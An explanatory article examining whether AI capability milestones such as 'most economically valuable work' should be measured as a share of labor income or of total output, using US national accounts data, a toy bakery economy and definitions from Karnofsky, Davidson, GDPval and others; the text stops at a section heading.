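# Labor income or total output as the base for AI capability milestones

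## What workers are paid and what the economy produces

AI companies and forecasters often describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by how much of the economy's work it could do. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use a specific share, often half. These thresholds are appealing because money, unlike any test score, provides a common unit for welding, tax advice and nursing.

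The trouble lies in the word "most". It means more than half, but the charter leaves open half of what.

The phrase can refer to either pay or output. On the first reading, an AI system meets the definition when it outperforms people at the work that earns more than half of all pay in a year. The second reading uses the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Pay accounts for only part of that value, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land, to profit and to taxes. In the United States, pay is between about half and three fifths of the total, depending on the measure, so half of all pay is only 25 to 30 percent of output. A forecaster who switches bases without noticing roughly halves or doubles the threshold.

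### Counting output and counting income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year or a quarter. The price of a finished product already covers the goods used up in making it, so statisticians avoid counting those goods twice by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms.

Suppose an economy consists of a mill and a bakery. The mill buys nothing and sells flour to the bakery for 30 units, and the bakery sells bread to households for 100. Total sales are 130, but households receive only 100 units' worth of bread. The mill's value added is 30, the bakery's is 100 − 30 = 70, and GDP is 100. If the bakery then pays an AI company 2 units for automated bookkeeping, the bakery's value added falls by 2, and the AI company's rises by 2 minus what it spends on electricity and rented computers.

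Every unit that households pay for bread becomes someone's income. Gross domestic income (GDI) is the total income generated by production, and in the toy economy it is again 100. If the bakery pays its workers 45 and the mill pays its workers 15, labor income is 60 and all other income is 40.

The 60 is labor compensation, which consists of wages, salaries and benefits such as the employer's contributions to pensions and health insurance. Part of the 40 is capital income, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other things made for use in production. Another part is what economists call rent, the income from something whose supply nobody can expand, such as a plot in the middle of a city. A tenant's monthly rent pays for both the building and the plot, so it is part capital income and part rent in this sense. The 40 also includes profit, which strictly means what a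 firm's owners keep after covering labor, materials, capital and land. The "corporate profits" in official statistics also include the return that shareholders get on the machines their company owns. Governments collect part of the 40 through sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs before the rest is distributed.

That leaves depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose through wear and age. Official tables list it as "consumption of fixed capital". It is part of GDP because a firm has to earn it from its sales like any other cost. But it makes nobody richer, because the firm needs that money to replace what wears out, such as a baker's ovens.

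GDP and GDI measure the same production from two sides, so they should be equal, but they differ slightly because statisticians build them from different source data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, calls the gap the "statistical discrepancy" and considers GDP more reliable (*Gross Domestic Income*, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026, GDP was $31.8 trillion at an annual rate and GDI was $31.5 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*. This 0.9 percent gap changes the labor share by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to matter for a milestone set at "half".

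The American accounts have the same layout as the toy economy. Of the $31.5 trillion:

- employees received $16.1 trillion, or 51 percent
- depreciation took $5.3 trillion, or 17 percent
- taxes on production and imports, less subsidies, took $2.2 trillion, or 7 percent
- the remaining $7.9 trillion, or 25 percent, was net operating surplus, the accountants' term for what is left over for capital, land, profit and the self-employed

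The first item, labor compensation, includes more than wages. Wages and salaries came to $13.3 trillion, or 42 percent of GDI, and employers' contributions made up the other 9 percentage points. Milestones of "half of all wages" and "half of all labor compensation" are fractions of different sums, though they may well cover the same tasks if benefits rise in step with pay.

National income is GDI minus depreciation, plus what Americans earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the United States. In early 2026 those two foreign flows nearly cancelled. National income was $26.3 trillion, and employee pay was 61 percent of it, compared with 51 percent of GDI. Pay is the same in both figures, and the ten-point difference comes almost entirely from subtracting depreciation from the denominator. In the toy economy, if the ovens and millstones lose 15 units of value in a year, net income is 85,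 and labor's 60 units are 71 percent of it.

Both denominators are valid. Net income is a better guide to who can afford what, while gross output better fits a claim about production, because replacing worn-out equipment is also production. The choice may matter more in the future because computer chips lose value faster than buildings, so an economy that ran largely on chips would have a wider gap between its gross and net figures.

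### Why there is no single US labor share

The labor share is labor compensation divided by a measure of income or output, though writers often quote it without saying which measure. Its value depends on whether the measure is gross or net and on two other choices, including how to treat the self-employed.

A self-employed plumber gets a single income from the business. Part of it pays for the plumber's work and part is a return on the van, the tools and the customer list, but no document splits the two. The national accounts record the whole sum as proprietors' income, not employee compensation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release behind the most quoted US labor share, assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly compensation as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees in the sector cost $45 an hour and the plumber works 2,000 hours.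 The method counts $90,000 as labor compensation. If the business made $120,000, the other $30,000 counts as income from capital. If it made only $60,000, the method still counts $90,000 as labor compensation, which leaves capital income of minus $30,000. The bureau (BLS) also includes unpaid relatives who help out in a family business in its count of hours worked, but has no estimate of compensation for them.

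The Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026), which corresponds to a BEA table of income by type, lists $2.1 trillion of proprietors' income in the third quarter of 2025, about 7 percent of GDI. The labor share of GDI in that quarter was 51 percent if none of this income is counted as labor income, and 58 percent if all of it is. The true share is somewhere between, and no survey will settle exactly where, because even a self-employed plumber could not say how much of his income comes from his work and how much from his capital.

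The other decision is which parts of the economy to include. In the toy economy, labor gets 45 of the bakery's 70 units and 15 of the mill's 30, so the labor share is 64 percent for the bakery alone and 50 percent for the mill alone.

The BLS figure is a share of output in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. That sector produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The remaining quarter includes government services and owner-occupied housing, which differ greatly in how much labor they involve. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide, which is mainly the pay of teachers, soldiers and clerks. The accounts treat people who own the home they live in as landlords renting to themselves, and add the estimated rent to GDP, although hardly any labor goes into providing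 this housing.

The Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026) break value added down by sector. In the first quarter of 2026, government produced $3.6 trillion of value added. Depreciation was a quarter of that, and nearly all the rest must be pay. Households and nonprofits produced $4.0 trillion, of which only 35 percent was pay. Together, these sectors had a labor share of about 54 percent. In the business sector, employees' pay was about 50 percent of value added, close to the 51 percent for the whole economy. Excluding government, households and nonprofits therefore changes the labor share little at present, because government's high share offsets the low share of households and nonprofits. The BLS figure for the same quarter was 53.7 percent, and most of the difference from the 50 percent business figure is the allowance for the self-employed.

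The most recent figure is lower, with employee compensation at 49.6 percent of GDI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in IBTimes' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy in Nearly a Century* (2026) and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The table compares this with the other measures.

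| What counts as labor income | Divided by | Period | Percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | GDI | Q3 2026 | 49.6 | IBTimes |
| Employee compensation | GDI | Q1 2026 (June figures) | 51.0 | Federal Reserve |
| Employee compensation plus an estimate for the self-employed | Nonfarm business output | Q2 2026 | 52.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Employee compensation plus all proprietors' income | GDI | Q3 2025 | 58.2 | Federal Reserve |
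| Employee compensation | National income, net of depreciation | Q1 2026 (June figures) | 61.1 | Federal Reserve |

The drop from 51.0 to 49.6 percent within half a year is partly due to a data revision. The first number comes from June 2026 tables, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has since revised its accounts. The June tables imply that employees received 51.6 percent of GDI in 2025, but BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), updated at the end of September, puts that year's share at 50.9 percent. If the revision lowered the early 2026 figure by as much, it explains about half of the apparent fall, and the rest was a real decline.

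The 52.8 percent from BLS, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, is similarly uncertain. In the September release, labor costs per unit of business output had risen 1.4 percent over the year and the price of that output had risen 4.7 percent, which implies that the labor share had fallen by about 3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series updated in November, shows a fall of only 1.8 percent for the same quarter and 1.6 percent for the third quarter. These are percentages of the share itself, and 1.6 percent of 53 is less than one percentage point. Either the 52.8 percent was revised up or the 2025 figures were revised down. BEA's revision of 2025 makes the second explanation quite likely, in which case the share is still near 52.8 percent.

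The labor share can fall even while paychecks grow. Hourly compensation in nonfarm business was 3.7 percent higher in the second quarter than a year before, though consumer prices had risen slightly more. Profits grew much faster, rising by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay, but the labor share was falling long before chatbots could have affected it.

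If "most economically valuable work" means most of output, an AI that did the work of every employee in the country, and nothing else, would fall just short of the threshold, because it would cover 49.6 percent of the income that production generates. Adding the work of the self-employed raises the share to a little above half. On this reading, an AI would have to do nearly all human work to meet the threshold, which is surely not what most people have in mind when they quote the phrase.

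### Where 55 to 60 percent comes from

Many people who learned some economics remember a labor share of 55 to 60 percent or more. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has estimated AI's likely effect on productivity, uses 57.6 percent for 2018–2022. Models of automation often assume 60 percent, as does the toy economy. The measures that get the most news coverage in 2026 are all lower than these figures.

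Part of the answer is age. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), a table that goes back to 1929, has employee compensation at 55 percent of GDI or more in every year from 1966 to 2004, with a peak of 58.4 in 1970. It fell to 52.2 in 2014, recovered a little, and was down to 51.9 by 2024 in that version of the accounts. (The table also corrects a detail in the recent coverage. IBTimes wrote that 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The share in 1929 itself was 49.5 percent, so 2026 would be the second such year on record.)

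The rest of the answer is how the share is calculated, and two methods still give results in the familiar range. Adding all proprietors' income to employee compensation gives 58 percent of GDI, as in the table. Dividing employee compensation by income net of depreciation gave 61 percent at the start of 2026, and would give just under 60 percent in the third quarter if depreciation were still a sixth of GDI. Acemoglu's number must also be based on a broader measure than employee compensation divided by GDI, which averaged 53.2 percent from 2018 to 2022.

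A labor share of 60 percent is a defensible round number for a model, but American employees today receive closer to 50 percent of GDP. The difference affects any threshold based on labor compensation. Half of labor compensation is 30 of the toy economy's 100 units of output, but only about 25 of every 100 dollars of actual US GDP.

News reports add to the confusion by attaching the wrong denominator to the BLS figure. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, presented it as a share of national income, above a chart of nonfarm business. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, called the 52.8 percent a share of GDP. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* says workers' share of "the nation's income" is at its lowest in almost 80 years, which is the length of the BLS series. These reports are right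 that the share is at a record low, which may be all their readers need, but using the wrong denominator causes a large error when converting the share into dollars. Applying the 53.7 percent of early 2026 to national income gives $14.1 trillion of pay, while employees received $16.1 trillion, not counting anything earned by the self-employed.

### Tasks, and whether AI can do them or does them

The national accounts record payments to people and firms but not what people do at work, and a milestone about "work" requires that information. Economists who study automation therefore divide production into tasks. A task is a unit of work that either a person or capital does, such as kneading dough, checking an invoice or deciding how much flour to order. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them.

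Saying that AI can do half of the work requires a weight for each task. Pay is the natural choice for tasks that people do. If the bakery's bookkeeper earns 4 units a year and spends a quarter of the time on invoices, invoicing has a weight of 1 unit. The weights of all human tasks in the toy economy add up to 60 units.

The oven also performs a task. Baking the bread is as necessary as kneading it, but the bakery pays for baking mostly through the price and upkeep of the oven, not through wages. A list of tasks weighted by pay therefore counts only the minutes someone spends watching the dial, while a list weighted by everything the bakery spends on production gives baking a substantial weight. The choice between labor income and total output thus also affects how tasks are weighted, which makes "work" in OpenAI's phrase as ambiguous as "most". Similarly, telephone exchanges once employed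 large numbers of people to connect calls by hand. Billions of calls are still connected every day, but connecting them now accounts for almost none of the wage bill.

Even on the broad list, the weights add up to slightly less than 100, because sales tax and the extra profit of a bakery with no competitor don't pay for any task. Some work is missing from both lists. Parents who cook dinner and look after their own children produce something of value, but no one pays them, so their work is counted in neither labor compensation nor GDP. National accounts include an estimated rent for homeowners who live in their own houses, but no estimated wage for the unpaid work of cleaning them.

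"Outperform humans at most economically valuable work" describes what AI can do, so a capable enough system would meet this standard even if it sat unused in a laboratory. GDP and labor compensation, however, record only what firms and households have paid for.

Suppose an AI company demonstrates a system that handles invoices, payroll and orders better than people do, and that these tasks earn 6 of the toy economy's 60 units of pay. Measured by capability, AI immediately gains 10 percent of labor compensation, but GDP is still 100 and workers still receive 60. Before the bakery switches to the system, it has to connect it to its records and find that it costs less than the bookkeeper, including the time someone spends catching its mistakes. The law may also require a human signature on the payroll, or the bookkeeper may have a contract until next year. Spending changes only when the bakery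 switches, and by then it may pay 2 units for work that used to cost 6.

AI can therefore reach a capability milestone without any effect showing in the national accounts, and a fall in the labor share alone is not evidence that it has reached one. Tests and trials are needed to find out whether AI can do a given task, but the accounts are still useful for these milestones because they supply the weights.

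Most real cases are less clear than the bakery's. For example, an AI system might draft the invoices while a person checks them and fixes one in twenty, so that the job takes one hour instead of six. Anyone who defines a threshold by tasks has to decide whether the AI did that task, did five sixths of it, or only helped.

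## Milestones stated as a share of wages

The simplest way to answer "half of what?" is to specify wages. Some definitions of advanced AI do this explicitly, while others use wages only in their calculations. These definitions also need a rule for shared tasks like the invoices.

### Half of the world's wages

The oldest of these definitions comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits any one of these descriptions:

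- it can do everything human scientists would have to do to develop a technology that then drives such a change
- it can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages", and it can do them "unaided and for costs in the same range" as hiring people
- it is itself the technology that drives the change, for example in surveillance or weapons

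An AI could therefore be able to do work that earns far less than half of all wages and still be transformative because of what it did for science. Karnofsky thought the opposite case less likely, because an AI able to do half of all paid work would probably be far better than people in some fields and so fit one of the other descriptions too.

The wage clause is unusually precise because it specifies a year, a cost and that the AI must work "unaided." The last condition rules out the invoice case, where a person has to correct the AI's drafts. According to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the Center for the Governance of AI reused the definition in 2018.

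The "and/or" matters because a share of jobs can differ widely from a share of wages. A programmer in California may earn as much as fifty farm workers in a poor country combined. Among those 51 people, an AI that could only program could do about 2 percent of the jobs, but that work would earn 50 percent of the wages.

Something similar is true within the United States. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* compares what people earn with how much of their job AI could do. That share is lowest in low-paid occupations, where much of the work is manual or personal, and generally rises with pay up to the 80th or 90th percentile, which includes many programmers and engineers. Generative AI should therefore reach half of US wages before it reaches half of US jobs, though cheap and capable robots could reverse the order.

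Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also put the threshold at half in a July 2025 podcast interview (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). In the Turing test, a judge chats with a hidden partner and has to guess whether it is a person or a machine. Mann used an economic version, in which an employer takes on an agent for one or three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that job. Mann would apply the test to a basket of jobs and call AI transformative once it passed for about "50% of money-weighted jobs".

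Mann did not say which money he meant. The comparison with inflation suggests he meant pay, because a price index weights bread by how much households spend on it, and most of what an employer spends on a job is the worker's pay.

Mann's test is harder to meet than Karnofsky's because it counts whole jobs, although both use 50 percent. Suppose AI can do tasks worth slightly more than half of the pay in every job in the toy economy. AI then has just over 30 of the 60 units, which meets Karnofsky's threshold. It may have none under Mann's rule, because few employers would hire a bookkeeper who could do only half the work.

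Mann, who credited someone else with inventing the test, added that the exact thresholds "don't really matter that much". That's fair for a choice between 45 and 55 percent, since a fast-improving AI might go from one to the other within months. But the choice of base does matter, because half of output would again mean nearly every job in the country.

### What Davidson means by "economic value"

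In other definitions the base is harder to identify. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from having large economic effects to doing all mental work. The period runs from AI that could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100 percent, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

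Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so some of a plumber's work counts. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to change their workflows as needed, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computer chips to replace everyone who does the task now. Davidson calls the 20 percent threshold fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

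With so much care over the other terms, it's odd that "economic value" has no definition. It could mean pay or output. The answer is in a footnote where Davidson works out what the 20 percent threshold is worth: world GDP is about $100 trillion, workers receive about half of it, and 20 percent of that half is $10 trillion a year. If the weights were shares of all output, the figure would be $20 trillion. Davidson uses the same method elsewhere to equate 1 percent of cognitive tasks with $0.5 trillion a year, so the base is clearly labor income. (The $10 trillion counts all paid work as cognitive. Davidson concedes that this makes it a bit high.)

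*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the web page that documents the model behind the report, instead gives a task's weight as its "share of output in 2020". This sounds like total output is the base, but the difference may not matter, because the weights come out the same on either base as long as those of all the human tasks are then scaled up to 100 percent. If invoicing earns 1 unit in the toy economy and kneading earns 3, invoicing is 1/60 of wages and 1/100 of output, and kneading is 3/60 of wages and 3/100 of output, so kneading counts three times as much as invoicing either way.

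The phrase "share of output" can be misread in two ways. A reader might skip the scaling and take 20 percent to mean a fifth of everything the economy produces, which is 20 units in the toy economy instead of 12. A reader might also count the equipment that people use. The value of an airline pilot's task would then include part of what the aircraft earns, and work with expensive machines would weigh more than equally well-paid desk work. Davidson's $10 trillion figure rules out both readings, but someone who saw only the web page couldn't know that. Davidson's earlier post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, has a smaller inconsistency, giving the year as 2022 in one place and 2020 in another.

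The more recent model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining both quantities. Each task has an expenditure share, which is the fraction of the economy's total spending that goes to it. The task's importance is this share divided by the labor share, which is set at 60 percent. A task with 3 percent of all spending therefore has 5 percent of all pay. If AI affects 30 percent of tasks in this model, it affects tasks that earned 30 percent of labor income in 2024.

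### How GDPval mixes the bases

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses both bases in turn. It has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet, collected from experienced professionals. Other professionals compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

They first chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Together these sectors produce about 76 percent of GDP. Within each sector they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60 percent of the tasks are digital. This gave them 44 occupations, because retail trade had only four. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

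So the first step uses output and the second uses wages, which gives strange results for sectors that produce a lot with little labor. Real estate, which includes the country's housing, is the largest of the nine sectors. The table covers five of them, and its last two columns are calculated from the figures in the paper.

| Sector | Share of GDP (percent) | Total wages of chosen occupations ($ billion) | Share of GDPval tasks (percent) | Share of wages covered (percent) |
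|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8 | 62 | 11 | 2 |
| Government | 11.3 | 118 | 11 | 4 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1 | 741 | 11 | 25 |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6 | 586 | 11 | 20 |
| Retail trade | 6.3 | 583 | 9 | 19 |

Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so the retail figure includes private detectives and all of the country's general and operations managers, even those who run factories. The managers account for $477 billion of the $583 billion.

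Neither base affects the GDPval score. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, and the main result is the percentage of AI's attempts that graders rated at least as good as the human expert's. For the best model in the 2025 paper, this was 47.6 percent. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count as much as the managers, who earn $477 billion. A score of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean half of GDP, half of wages, or half of the $3 trillion. Anyone with the results for each occupation could weight them by the wages in the paper, which would give a more useful score for judging a milestone like Karnofsky's.

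The $3 trillion is roughly a quarter of US wages and a tenth of GDP. Even this overstates what GDPval covers. The total includes $323 billion of pay for registered nurses, but the benchmark has no physical tasks, so it leaves out the hands-on part of their work.

### The argument for wages

The case for using wages as the base is short:

1. The milestone concerns human work, and how much of it AI could do.
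2. Wages are what buyers pay for human work.
3. So a task's share of all wages is the right weight for it.

A share of wages looks better when compared with the alternatives. A count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Bookkeeping might be one task or fifty, but the toy economy's bookkeeper earns 4 units either way. A count of hours gives an hour of washing dishes the same weight as an hour of surgery.

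Economic theory also supports wage weights, at least for small changes. If AI makes invoicing 10 percent cheaper, and invoicing costs 1 of the toy economy's 100 units, the economy saves 0.1 units. The same improvement in a task that costs 8 units saves 0.8. The economy's percentage gain equals the percentage fall in a task's cost times the task's share of spending, a result known as Hulten's theorem. The theorem assumes that markets are competitive and the change is small. Korinek and colleagues use it to estimate how task-level improvements affect overall productivity, but they solve the full model for their more extreme scenarios.

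Wage weights are also practical because governments already publish pay by occupation. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) used such data to estimate that 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion, goes to skills that existing AI tools can perform, compared with 2.2 percent in the technology jobs where AI was already visibly in use. It counted a skill if AI had demonstrated it in at least one context, which is a much more generous test than Karnofsky's "unaided" and doesn't measure whether employers have switched to AI. On the other hand, it left out robots, and AI has improved a great deal since late 2025. The estimate is more useful as evidence that progress toward a wage-based milestone can be measured than as a guide to where AI is now.

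### How far pay can mislead

The argument holds only if people earn roughly what their work is worth to the buyer, and often they don't. The only hospital in a town can pay its nurses less than they would get if a second hospital opened, and members of a profession that limits entry can charge more than they otherwise could.

In the same interview, Mann was asked about reports that Meta was offering AI researchers $100 million. He thought the offers were real and called that sum, spread over four years, "pretty cheap compared to the value created to the business". Running a company's models a few percent more efficiently is worth an enormous amount to a company of Anthropic's size. If Mann is right, even these researchers' work is worth more than they are paid.

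Gaps between pay and contribution distort the weights only if they differ between the tasks that AI can do and the others. If every employer paid workers 20 percent less than they contributed, each task's share of wages would stay the same. But suppose AI can do tasks that earn 30 of the toy economy's 60 units of wages, and the people who do them get only 80 percent of what they contribute, while everyone else gets the full value. The contributions are then 37.5 and 30 units, so AI's share is 56 percent instead of 50. This error is far smaller than the one from confusing wages with output. Its direction isn't obvious, since both star researchers and hospital cleaners may earn less than they contribute.

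A deeper problem is that pay reflects the value of a little more or less of some kind of work, not the value of having it at all. Invoicing earns 1 unit in the toy economy, but if nobody sent invoices, the flour mill would soon go out of business and there would be no bread. So AI that can do tasks earning half of all wages can't necessarily do half of what makes human work valuable. I doubt any set of weights could fix this, because the losses from removing each essential task on its own would add up to far more than 100 percent of output.

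Weighting by wages also gives a few very high earners a great deal of influence. If a researcher gets $100 million over four years, an AI that could replace that researcher would count as much toward a milestone as one that could replace 250 accountants earning $100,000 a year. Korinek and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that everyone within a broad group of occupations earns the same. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by total pay, which includes the highest salaries in full, but priced individual tasks at the median hourly wage, which a few huge salaries barely affect.

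A milestone stated as a share of wages gives almost no weight to some of the people with the most influence over a company. A founder who takes a salary of one dollar and owns a tenth of the shares earns nearly all of their income from ownership, so their work hardly appears in wages. Karnofsky's alternative counts jobs, so a founder, a researcher and an accountant each have the same weight. A forecaster worried about the top of the pay scale could report both measures and check whether they differ.

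The remaining objection is to basing the milestone on human work at all. A share of wages gives no weight to work done by machines, such as the oven's baking, yet the economists Jones and Tonetti find that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) has historically grown mainly because capital got better at its tasks. They estimate that, within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out further improvement in tasks that capital already performed before 2024, and that this improvement may be an important source of growth.

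The omission is reasonable for a milestone about replacing people, since OpenAI's charter compares AI with humans, and humans don't do the oven's work. But if AI designed an oven that baked the same bread with half the energy, the toy economy would be richer without any change in AI's share of wage-weighted tasks.

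## Milestones stated in terms of output

An output-based milestone would count the better oven. But people use "output" for several kinds of milestone: how fast the economy grows, how much of its income goes to AI, and how much a single company earns. An economy can pass one of these thresholds while staying far from the others. For example, if AI became nearly free, GDP could grow very fast while AI companies took in little money.

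### How fast the economy grows

The loosest growth milestone is Karnofsky's change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read this phrase imagine something much too small, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". His charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

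Defining a milestone as a change "comparable" to an earlier one conveys the size of the change but doesn't provide a threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that it's unclear what would count as comparable. It also notes that a technology can transform one important part of life without having many economic uses, as nuclear weapons transformed war. A milestone based on GDP would have missed nuclear weapons.

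According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent.

GDP would grow faster than TFP, because a richer economy also builds more machines. In the textbook growth model with a constant number of workers, output eventually grows at the TFP growth rate divided by the labor share. TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent a year therefore means GDP growth of 6 to 10 percent if the labor share is 50 percent, or 5 to 8 percent if it is 60 percent. So even a growth milestone can depend on which labor share someone uses.

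Other thresholds refer to GDP directly. One is world GDP growth above about 10 percent a year, roughly three times the recent rate. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's agenda, mentions a threshold of at least 30 percent, about ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age. Output doubles in 23 years at 3 percent growth, in about 7 years at 10 percent, and in less than 3 years at 30 percent.

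An economy can cross a GDP threshold without crossing a TFP threshold. The research organization RAND describes growth in output per hour as the sum of contributions from better workers, more capital and TFP, which is the growth the first two don't explain. If companies replace their staff by buying millions of chips and robots, statisticians will attribute much of the extra output to capital. In the extreme case, where machines do all the work, including building more machines, GDP could grow by 10 percent a year with no TFP growth. A TFP threshold is therefore a poor choice for anyone who expects AI to act mainly as a huge new supply of workers.

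### What counts as AI's part of GDP

AI reaches a share-based milestone when it accounts for more than a set fraction of GDP, which one forum proposal puts at half. The difficulty is deciding which output to attribute to AI.

Suppose the company that does the toy bakery's bookkeeping with AI charges 2 units. It pays 1 unit to rent computers and 0.1 for other purchases. The bakery's value added is now 68 units. GDP is still 100, so each number in the table is also a percentage of GDP.

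| What counts as AI's part | Units |
|---|---|
| Sales of the AI company | 2.0 |
| Value added of the AI company | 0.9 |
| Rental payments for its computers | 1.0 |
| Value added of the bakery, because it uses AI | 68.0 |

The bakery's 68 units are too broad a measure, because by the same logic electricity would account for nearly all of GDP. The AI company's value added would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 if the company bought its computers instead of renting them, even though the bakery would get the same service. Rental payments leave out the value of the AI model itself.

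That leaves the 2 units the bakery pays, which cover both the AI and the equipment it runs on. This is the best basis for an AI income share, the fraction of GDP paid for the services of AI systems and their computing equipment. But adding up the sales of all the companies involved would count the rented computers twice, just as it would count the mill's flour twice.

Real accounts can differ even more than those of the toy company. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) examines Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips and has them made abroad. In a simplified example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, and an American data center buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has sales of $40,000 and value added of $30,000. Yet the chip adds nothing to US GDP, because statisticians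 count the data center's $50,000 as investment and then subtract $50,000 as imports.

Nvidia's $30,000 should also appear as an export, but it doesn't, because Nvidia sells the chip overseas and the chip never passes through US customs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks the data to record such sales. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026. GDI includes this income, so it is a better denominator for an AI share that counts Nvidia, though including it raises the denominator by only about 0.4 percent. The omission has a larger effect on measured growth. Epoch AI estimates that it has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and that this could approach 2 points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace.

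Goldman Sachs found similar differences for American suppliers of AI infrastructure as a group. Their revenue had risen by $400 billion since 2022, according to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*, while AI had added $160 billion to economic activity and only $45 billion to official GDP. Fortune (2025) reported the bank's explanation that a component counts only when someone sells the final product. That might explain a delay, but a chip's value should eventually be counted in the price of the laptop that contains it. Nvidia's missing exports probably better explain a lasting gap.

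### An estimate for the whole country

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate AI's part of the US economy by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. Its GDP is the value of everything it produces for final use, including new AI models, minus what it imports.

They calculate this "AI GDP" for 2025 as follows:

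- AI services brought in $164 billion
- computing for research and training, which counts as investment in models, was worth $110 billion
- electricity and labor cost $23 billion, which leaves $251 billion

That is about 0.8 percent of US GDP. The figure is rough because companies publish little of the necessary data. Korinek and McKelvey infer the amount of computing from electricity use and value it at rental prices. They then assume that half of it goes to research and training, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. This method has the advantage of covering free chatbots and AI that companies run on their own machines, much as the national accounts estimate a rent for people who own their homes. But the island's GDP excludes the pay of the engineers who run AI services, which ordinary value added would include.

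Falling prices are a bigger problem for share-based milestones than any of these assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI services at a given level of performance falls about 94 percent a year, or sixteenfold. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate of thirteenfold. As a result, AI GDP grew sixfold in dollars between 2023 and 2025 but more than 700-fold after adjusting for quality.

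At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion, about as much as US GDP. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure doesn't mean that AI was already half of the economy. But the calculation shows how AI could do far more work each year while its share of GDP stayed small. Computer chips' share of GDP also remained modest through decades of enormous improvement. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may eventually be different, because its price could fall more slowly once it competes mainly with human workers instead of the previous year's AI.

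### Data centers are spending on AI

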